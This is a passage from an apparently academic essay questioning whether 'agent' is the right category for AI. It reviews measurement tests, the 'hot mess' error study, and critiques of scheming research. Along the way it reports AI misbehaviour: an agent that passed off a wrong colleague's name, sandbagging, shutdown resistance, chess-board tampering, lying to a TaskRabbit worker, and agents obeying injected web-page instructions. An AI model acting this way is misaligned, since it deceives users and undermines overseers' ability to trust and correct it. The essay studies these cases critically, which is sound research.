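This seems to conflict with the proof by Jørgensen and colleagues that combining parts that follow fixed rules can't produce an adaptive agent. But a language model can adapt within its context, as Miehling and colleagues' rating allows, so the proof may not apply. It does show that interaction can't make a system adaptive if none of its parts can adapt. A harder problem is that a system can appear to meet its objective without doing so. Miehling and colleagues describe an AI agent in a simulated workplace that couldn't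 find a particular colleague, so it gave another user that colleague's name. Adding more agents would help only if at least one of them could tell that the objective hadn't been met.

#### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is a status people give each other, whereas all the proposals above treat it, or whatever replaces it, as a fact about how a system behaves. They adopt a definition from the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, which divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others praise or blame the behaviour, and that the agent has rights and duties concerning it. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in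 the 1990s. All six included control, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of accountability.

They therefore think it makes no sense to call AI models "increasingly agentic", as if agency were a quantity inside a model. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". On their view, a system can gain or lose agency without any change in how it works. California, for example, has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate. Someone who uses the agent ontology would say that revoking permission changes what the car may do, but that the car is still the sort of system that steers towards a destination.

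One objection is that a mouse pursues cheese although nobody holds it accountable. Timaite and Castelle could call this pursuit flexibility and still deny that it is agency. They insist on accountability partly for political reasons. If people come to see a model as an agent, the company that built it may escape blame for what the model does. To test whether we really treat AI systems as agents, they ask whether we would give one a gift and expect something in return.

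This is a good argument against using a score to decide who is responsible, but a weaker one against measurement, because flexibility might still come in degrees even if accountability doesn't. Timaite and Castelle make a more damaging point about experiments on deception. Researchers who tell a model that it wants something it could get by deceiving someone have already treated the model as an agent. If the model then deceives, the experiment shows how well it plays the part they gave it, but provides little evidence about whether it had any such aim before.

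### Letting each field keep its own agent

Pluralists think it is a mistake to look for a single best way to divide up intelligence. Hallgren (2026) argues in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* that each science has developed the concept of an agent that suits its own questions. The main example is a slime mould, a single cell without a brain that can find the shortest path between pieces of food in a maze. It spreads into every corridor, then withdraws from the useless ones. If someone blocks the best path, it switches to the next best.

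A control theorist can model each tube of the slime mould as something like a thermostat. Hallgren gives the equation

dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σ (ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

in which ρᵢ is the density of living material in tube i, ρᵢ* is the density at which the tube aims, and the sum runs over the neighbouring tubes j. The numbers α and β determine how strongly a tube corrects itself and how easily material flows between tubes. Suppose there are two connected tubes with targets of 1 and 0, and α and β are equal. The densities settle at 2/3 and 1/3 wherever they start. The model therefore predicts that the slime mould will learn nothing from one trial to the next, because each trial ends in the same state.

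Hallgren expects other fields to describe the same slime mould differently. Developmental biologists see many small regions with their own goals, whose cooperation lets the whole organism respond sensibly to new obstacles. Computer scientists see a physical process running a search algorithm, and estimate how its running time grows with the size of the maze. Cognitive scientists would probably deny that the slime mould is an agent, because it doesn't represent goals or remember what it has learned. Hallgren concludes that none of these descriptions is simply wrong, since each predicts well in some contexts.

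Pluralism is most convincing when researchers in different fields are asking different questions. An estimate of how long the search takes doesn't compete with an account of how the tubes exchange material. But some of the predictions do compete. If a slime mould improved with practice, the control theorist's equation would be wrong about learning, for biologists as well as engineers. The descriptions are also incomplete. If every tube had the same target density, they would all settle at it and no path would stand out, so the equation gives the shortest path only if something else sets the right targets. The biologists' formula makes the organism's goal an unspecified function of the goals of its regions, so it can't be used to make predictions until someone specifies the function.

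Another pluralist suggestion is to trace how the fields' concepts developed from each other, as biologists trace species, to learn which ones researchers can safely combine. An economist may see an ant colony as a market in which scent trails act as prices, while a biologist may see it as a single organism. The history of both ideas might reveal assumptions they share. But it wouldn't show that either idea fits ants, since a field can keep a concept out of habit.

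### The practical case for keeping agents

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, defends the agent ontology by arguing that goal-directed systems are what people want to build and what they fear. Someone who asks an AI system to cure a disease wants it to get around unforeseen obstacles. The same ability makes a system dangerous if it pursues the wrong thing. A theory without goal-directedness would therefore leave out what most people want the theory for. This defence can stand even if Beard is right that agents are not a natural kind. Nobody thinks bridges are a natural kind either, but engineers have a useful theory of them.

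Incentives may also make the category fit better over time. The broader the job, the more useful it is for a system to work out how to do it, and companies will pay for systems that can. Training in complicated or competitive environments also tends to reward systems that plan further ahead. For artificial agents, the market could therefore be the mechanism that Boyd's account of kinds requires.

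It is uncertain how far this argument goes. Tasks that people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa (Moravec's paradox), so scientific research might be easier to automate than the drives that come naturally to every animal. Customers also want a system that does what they ask, and such a system need not have aims that outlast the job. Drexler could therefore accept everything about the incentives and still expect AI to take the form of services.

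Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, makes a more technical case for adding the agent to the units computer scientists think in, alongside the procedure, the file and the process (a running program that the operating system keeps separate from others). Computer scientists have repeatedly made progress by choosing new units like these. In Foster's summary, "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An agent has a goal, a memory, an interface with its environment, and a "policy generator" that produces courses of action as it runs. This definition excludes a language model without memory. It also excludes a program that restores a server to its specified settings, because its developers fixed the policy in advance.

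One objection to the proposal is that planning programs, including one that controlled a spacecraft, have produced new courses of action for decades. Foster replies that engineers had to give those programs a complete model of the possible states and actions. A current AI agent has to work out for itself what a tool will do and whether it can undo an action.

Foster judges the proposal by whether its unit makes problems easy to state, possible to solve, and natural to combine. He thinks agency does best on the first criterion. For example, an agent that monitors a company's servers may respond to a fault by renting more machines, and nobody notices the cost until it has overspent. An agent that reads a web page may obey an instruction hidden there. Both are problems of controlling behaviour that nobody specified in advance. Foster regards meeting the other two criteria as a research programme.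 In particular, nobody has settled what should happen to an agent's permissions, budget and responsibilities when it hands part of a task to another agent.

Foster's examples also show that some of the engineering depends little on goals. Foster doubts that anyone can prove that a policy generator will never choose a harmful action, and recommends building small, trusted mechanisms around it that make the action impossible. A spending limit, for example, works whatever the agent is trying to do. If text on a web page can change what an agent pursues, its goal is not a secure, separate part of it, even though the definition lists it as one. Foster's argument that engineers need to treat agents as units is strong, but it doesn't show that their goals are equally well defined.

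The table gives one case for each proposal in which it and the agent ontology would lead to different expectations.

| Basic category | What a goal becomes | Where the predictions differ |
|---|---|---|
| Separable parts | A component that users can swap | A strong planner needn't favour any aim of its own |
| Six graded traits | Something made of the system's own concepts | The system may ignore extreme ways to succeed |
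| Shards | Many drives tied to contexts | Trade-offs change with the surroundings |
| Optimising systems | The states to which a whole system tends | Moving one part elsewhere may end the pursuit |
| Services | A bounded task that somebody orders | Services automate research without a unified agent |
| Simulated characters | A trait of the character | Narrow training can change behaviour everywhere |
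| Active inference | An expected state | A mouse may prefer the less reliable door |
| Cultural technologies | The aims of makers and users | Models learn little by exploring |
| Systems of people and models | A task that a person supplies | The whole can reason in ways its members can't |
| Social status | An aim for which others hold the agent to account | Agency can change while the system stays the same |

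## How to test one set of categories against another

Supporters of agents, shards, services or simulated characters can each find cases that suit their categories. To compare the categories fairly, researchers have to decide beforehand what would count against each set. They could check how accurate each set's predictions are relative to how complex the set is to state, and whether findings about some members of a category apply to the others. They could also check whether they can change goals and capabilities separately, whether different methods of measuring them agree, and whether independent learners arrive at the same categories. Each of these tests can mislead, so a result on one is stronger evidence when the others support it.

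### Prediction at equal cost

A longer description can always fit past behaviour better, so a fair comparison has to penalize length. Information theory measures both length and fit in bits. If a model gave a choice the probability p, recording that choice takes −log₂ p bits, so surprising choices take more. The model's score is the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to record every choice, and a lower score is better.

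Suppose a mouse makes a series of left-or-right choices in a maze. An observer who can only guess needs 1 bit to record each choice. A second observer uses a goal model, "it wants the cheese and usually takes the shortest way", which takes 60 bits to state, and then needs 0.45 bits per choice. A third uses a list of habits, such as "turn left at the water bottle". The list takes 200 bits to state, but this observer then needs only 0.40 bits per choice.

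| Choices recorded | Goal model | List of habits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 510 bits | 600 bits |
| 2,800 | 1,320 bits | 1,320 bits |
| 10,000 | 4,560 bits | 4,200 bits |

The goal model gives the shorter description below 2,800 choices, and the list does above that. Suppose someone moves the walls after 10,000 choices. The goal model still needs 0.45 bits per choice, but many of the old habits no longer apply, so the list now needs 0.90. The list's 360-bit advantage is gone after another 800 choices. The second observer could write a new list using another 200 bits, but it would save only 0.05 bits per choice over the goal model, so making up those 200 bits would take 4,000 choices. The better description therefore depends on how often the mouse's surroundings change.

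Evidence would favour the agent ontology if, for many kinds of system, goal models still described behaviour in few bits through distribution shifts that researchers had chosen in advance. Evidence would count against it if habits or shards predicted behaviour just as well after the shift. A single failure usually counts only against one goal. In the CoinRun experiment on goal misgeneralisation, "it wants the coin" stopped predicting the agent's behaviour when the coin moved, but "it wants to go right" still predicted it. An observer who searches for a goal that fits after the shift should add the bits needed to specify that goal to the model's total, which is about 10 bits for one goal out of 1,000 equally likely candidates.

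It is easy to bias this test by accident. The 60 bits cover the mouse's goal but hardly anything about its planner, which accounts for all the mouse's skill and errors and might take thousands of bits to describe. Leaving the planner out is fair only if the same planner also works for other animals, so that its bits can be spread across all of them. The number of bits also depends on the description language, and a different language could reverse the 140-bit difference between the two models. The difference of 0.05 bits per choice doesn't depend on the language, so the comparison is more reliable with long records than with short ones. A goal model may also take far more computing to apply than a list of habits, and an observer with little time should count that too.

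### Whether findings carry over

If "agent" is a natural kind, knowing that something is an agent should help us predict properties that played no part in classifying it. Researchers could sort systems by whether they adapt when the effects of their actions change, as Kenton and colleagues propose, and then compare the two groups on something else, such as how much they explore when their usual route is blocked. The results would support the agent ontology if the agents explored more than the non-agents, especially in kinds of system nobody had studied before. They would count against it if the agents didn't explore more, or if a different category, such as "animal", predicted exploring just as well.

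A finding about agents failed to carry over to financial markets. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, describes the case in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). According to coherence theorems, a system that nobody can pump money out of maximises expected utility. Yet even ideal markets generally have no utility function, although markets are extremely hard to exploit. Suppose the traders in a market hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares between them, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they'll then swap Apple for Google depends on the trades that got them there, because some sequences of trades leave more of the wealth with people who like Apple. The theorems assume that preferences don't depend on how a system reached its current holdings.

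When real systems don't match the theorems about ideal agents, Wentworth would revise the theorems, because the mismatch suggests that something is wrong with the mathematics. He treats "agency" as a cluster of concepts, including optimisation and world models, that researchers have to work out together. Newton similarly had to work out force, mass and acceleration together, and the simple relation F = ma was a sign that he had the right ones. Revising the theorems is reasonable, but it could also protect the category "agent" from any counterexample. A revision should count in favour of "agent" only if it leads to a new, correct prediction.

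Wentworth also suggests that we can recognise a wrong concept when theorems about it assume a lot and conclude little. By this standard, Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models does fairly well. It assumes a lot, namely competence at a very wide range of goals, but its conclusion is substantial and isn't part of the definition.

Sometimes a different category explains a property that agents share. Wentworth observes that organisms are consistently modular, meaning that their parts interact more within groups than between them, and that neural networks seem to be modular too. Both come from a selection process, natural selection in one case and training in the other. If selection explains the modularity, the finding generalizes from organisms to networks because both are selected systems, and calling them agents adds nothing to the explanation.

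This test misleads when the cases are not independent. Mammals share ancestors and language models share training text, so a property found in fifty language models may count as one finding rather than fifty. The properties may not be independent either. If "persistence" and "adaptation" are two names for one ability, we learn nothing from finding them together.

### Changing goals and capabilities separately

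If goals and capabilities are separate, an experimenter should be able to change either one without changing the other. For example, feeding a mouse can change what it seeks, and covering its eyes can change what it is able to do. If every change to one also changed the other, that would count against the agent ontology.

Instructions are often enough to change a language model's goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming. When researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous information, it did. It gave the right answers under control instructions, so it still had the knowledge.

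The evidence from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, is less clear. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. A model that had only lost its abilities would have produced nonsense, so the training seems to have changed the model's aims more than its competence. But it changed many aims at once, which is a problem for the view that a goal is a component one can replace on its own.

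The model trained on questions whose answer was always A shows how the test can mislead. Its score on an ordinary test would probably have fallen, and researchers might have concluded that it had lost knowledge it had only stopped using. They could check by briefly retraining such a model. If a few dozen examples restore the old score across many subjects, the knowledge must have survived, because so few examples could not have taught it again.

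A better harness raised GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, presumably without changing what the model was trying to do. Observers can't confirm from the scores alone that the goal stayed the same, because they could attribute any change in score to either the goal or the capability. To separate the two, they need a measure of goals that doesn't depend on performance, and some reason to trust it.

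### Agreement between methods

Psychologists faced this problem with properties such as anxiety, which have no standard to measure against, as length has the standard metre. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the theoretical property it is meant to measure. Researchers use a theory to state how the property relates to other properties and to things people can observe, then check those relations. If the theory implies that anxiety rises before an examination but scores on an anxiety test don't, the test or the theory is wrong. A theory of goal-directedness might similarly imply that a system's score falls when someone adds random errors to its actions.

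Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a practical procedure in 1959, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations. Suppose they measure the goal-directedness and the capability of many systems, once from behaviour and once with internal probes. These invented correlations show two possible results:

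| What the researchers compare | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness from behaviour and from probes | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Capability from behaviour and from probes | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Goal-directedness and capability, both from behaviour | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Goal-directedness and capability, both from probes | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Goal-directedness by one method, capability by the other | 0.15 | 0.15 |

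The result is favourable if different methods of measuring the same property agree, and if a single method gives distinct results for different properties. It is unfavourable if the scores depend more on the method than on the property, so that behavioural scores mostly reflect something about behavioural tests rather than the properties they are supposed to measure.

Without a check like this, researchers can easily trust a label too much. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that researchers using factor models name a factor and then imply that it is real, when "verbal ability" may be only shorthand for the correlations between certain tests. But Everitt also thought that latent variables could be very helpful to a scientist who already had a theory about them.

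Tom Everitt and colleagues' study of language models fills only part of such a matrix, because every task involved stacking or sorting blocks and every score was based on the models' behaviour.

Agreement between two methods can also be misleading. If researchers train a probe on labels that come from a behavioural score, the probe will agree with the score even where the score is wrong. Two methods may also disagree because each accurately measures a different real property that goes by the same name, so disagreement doesn't always mean failure.

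### Convergence between independent learners

If "agent" marks a real division, learners with different histories might all discover it. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis generalizes this idea. *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of his work, states it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against the hypothesis, describes an abstraction as a relatively low-dimensional summary that keeps the information relevant for prediction.

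*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one learner's concept must translate into another's. Suppose both learners observe the same two parts of the world. A natural latent is a variable that satisfies two conditions. A learner can work it out from either part alone, and once the learner knows it, neither part helps predict the other.

Suppose two films show the same mouse in different mazes. "It wants cheese" meets the first condition if each film alone makes the goal clear. It probably fails the second, because the films also share the mouse's limp and its fondness for left turns. Someone who knew only the goal could still learn something about one film from the other. The natural latent, if there is one, would include the goal, the limp and the habits. By this test, "this particular mouse" may therefore be a better category than "this goal".

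#### Whether networks are converging

The best-known evidence of convergence concerns neural networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which increasingly capable networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text. In one measure, for each photograph, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly, and the ten whose captions a language network represented most similarly to that photograph's caption. The score was the share of the ten that appeared in both lists. With 1,024 photographs, two unrelated networks would score 10/1,023 on average, or about 1%.

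In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that network size inflates some of the evidence that networks represent inputs similarly. Networks that use more numbers to represent each input look more similar by chance on "global" measures, which compare the whole arrangement of inputs. Networks with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match is more likely to look high by chance when researchers report only that one. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues took 204 pairs of vision and language models, shuffled the pairing of images and captions, and used how similar the networks still looked to set a threshold for chance.

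After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common global measure of similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on how far apart those things are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

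Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected global measure still rose with model size in their main setting. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

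Shi and colleagues also examine a study which found that networks share far fewer nearest neighbours when the collection of images is larger. They attribute at least part of the drop to scale. A spaniel's ten nearest neighbours may be assorted dogs in a small collection, but in a huge one they may all be spaniels in the same pose, and two networks are much less likely to have those in common.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes shared relations from shared distances. Shi and colleagues report that it found convergence both in neighbours and in "spanning trees", which connect all the inputs using links with the shortest total length. But in the pairs of models they studied, about 88% of the links that two trees shared were between nearest neighbours. The second measure therefore mostly repeated the first, so agreement between the two adds little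 evidence of convergence.

Even people who accept the convergence disagree about what it means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, because some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations.

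All of this bears on agents only indirectly, because two networks can agree that a mouse is close to a rat without either having a category for agents. For a more direct test, researchers could show independently trained networks films of animals, robots, thermostats and rolling balls. The agent ontology would gain support if the networks grouped together the things that pursue goals, however different they looked, and lose support if they consistently settled on some other grouping. The networks would have to learn without human text, because people write constantly about what others want, and two language models that share the category of an agent may both have learned it from that writing.

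### Steady errors or scattered ones

A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models' errors follow this pattern or are scattered. One of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had suggested in an earlier essay that more intelligent things tend to be more of a "hot mess", meaning that a single goal describes their behaviour less well.

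They put the same question to a model many times, usually 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its error comes entirely from variance.

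The following invented cases use one of the study's several measures, the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's answer and the correct one. The question has four options, and the correct answer is A.

| The model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All four options equally often | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
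| A in 90% of runs, B in 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

#### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about the models' attitudes to things like being shut down. On all the tasks, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

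Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the scatter in most cases. Averaging E answers reduced it a lot, cutting the variance to about 1/E of its former size while leaving the bias unchanged. But averaging is seldom possible when an action can't be undone.

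Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less scattered on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to stay on course over many steps.

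In a survey by Sohl-Dickstein, one group of people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The two groups had only 11 members in total, so the result shows more about how people use the words "intelligent" and "coherent" than about the entities.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly specified training objectives, because a model that becomes very good at pursuing the wrong objective would have little variance, so nearly all its remaining error would be bias.

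#### What the critics say

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. By this definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent, while an excellent model whose few errors are random is almost perfectly incoherent. RobertM also thinks the paper emphasises the results that support its case. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

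RobertM adds that, in the experiment with small networks, bias from a lack of ability is not the same as bias from a wrong aim. This seems right. If a tiny network consistently misses the lowest point, we can't tell from its errors alone whether it is aiming there badly or aiming somewhere else. Splitting error into bias and variance doesn't separate goals from competence, because incompetence can be just as consistent as a wrong goal.

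The research team accepted part of the criticism, conceding in one reply under the post that "coherence" was a confusing name for something more like "cross-sample error-consistency", and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the hastily written blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He considers the effect of task length extremely robust, and expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He also argues that the method does not overlook deceptive schemers, because a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which would appear as bias.

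That answer works for a model that schemes every time, but not for one that schemes occasionally, as the last row of the invented table shows. The model in that row always makes the same mistake, but because it does so rarely, the measure counts 90% of the error as scatter. A model that pursued the same harmful aim in one run out of ten would therefore look accident-prone. To tell the two apart, researchers would also have to compare the wrong answers only with each other.

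*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the main result comes from how the questions are built, not from the models. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support almost any of them, so longer attempts would end in more varied answers. Another commenter thought the main finding obvious, since everyone makes more random mistakes on harder tasks. A third pointed out that random choice is sometimes the best strategy, as in many games, so the measure could count excellent play as incoherent. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the scatter has at least three causes, which need different remedies.

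The best defence came from a commenter who argued that a capable planner with the wrong goal would know the best option for that goal and usually take it, so its failures would be consistent. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not such a planner, although the commenter considered them "extremely weak" evidence about much more capable AI.

The results count mainly against the claim that a single hidden goal explains these models' failures, and less against the agent ontology as a whole. The experiments measured errors on tasks with known right answers, and a model that reliably solves a task adds nothing to either part of the error. The scatter also fits the description "It is trying to do the task and sometimes loses its way" quite well, and that still describes an agent with a goal.

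### Reading too much into anecdotes

Researchers can also draw conclusions about agents by collecting impressive examples instead of running any of these tests. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Many people concluded that she was combining words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He recorded every exchange and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange. The simpler explanation was that Nim had learned to keep signing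 until a treat arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in much of the work on scheming up to mid-2025. In the famous story that GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and lied to him by claiming to be blind, the researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the website, because the model couldn't browse. In a study of models that cheat at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these may just have been bad moves.

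Their most useful suggestion is to keep the conflict between instructions but change the story around it. A model told to answer as many questions as possible, and also to shut itself down, sometimes carries on answering, which looks like a survival instinct. But a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver in the same way. If it wavers equally often, conflicting instructions explain the shutdown result, and we needn't suppose that the model wants to survive. If it resists shutdown much more often than it changes desserts, that is evidence against this explanation.

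Summerfield and colleagues distinguish propensity, the tendency to attempt something, from capability. Elaborate scenarios mostly provide evidence about capability. They compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show how the actor behaves at home. The comparison has limits, because a model connected to real tools can do real damage while playing a part. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that future systems are unlikely to scheme. An anecdote can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is or that a goal explains it better than a habit does.

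### Categories that change what they describe

All five tests assume that describing a system doesn't change it. Ian Hacking argued that this is often false of people. When people learn how others classify them, they change their behaviour, and the classification then has to change too. He called this a looping effect. His best-known example is multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in the 1970s and 1980s, patients reported more personalities and more dramatic ones, which changed what doctors expected to find.

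Beard worries that describing AI systems as goal-directed could help make them so, which suggests a similar loop. A model trained on such descriptions may write as though it had goals, researchers may then describe it as an agent, and their words may end up in the next model's training text. Unlike Hacking's patients, the model doesn't have to recognise itself in the text, because training makes it imitate the text anyway. Developers can add a second loop. If they think of AI in terms of agents, they will give models memory, tools and long tasks, and goals will then better predict the models' behaviour.

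Such a system could genuinely pass every test. Its goals would predict its behaviour with little computation, and independently trained models would share a concept of what an agent is. The goals would be real, as Boyd's reply to Hacking implies. But the result would show only that systems built from our descriptions take the form of agents, not that intelligence in general does.

Researchers could measure the effect by training two models that differ only in whether their training text describes AI systems as agents. If the model trained without those descriptions scored much lower for goal-directedness, the descriptions would account for part of the other model's score. If the scores were the same, the goals would have to come from somewhere else, such as rewards for finishing tasks or the many stories about people and animals in both models' training text. Removing those stories as well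 would leave very little text to train on. Studies of animals are useful here because animals don't learn their behavior by reading descriptions of it.
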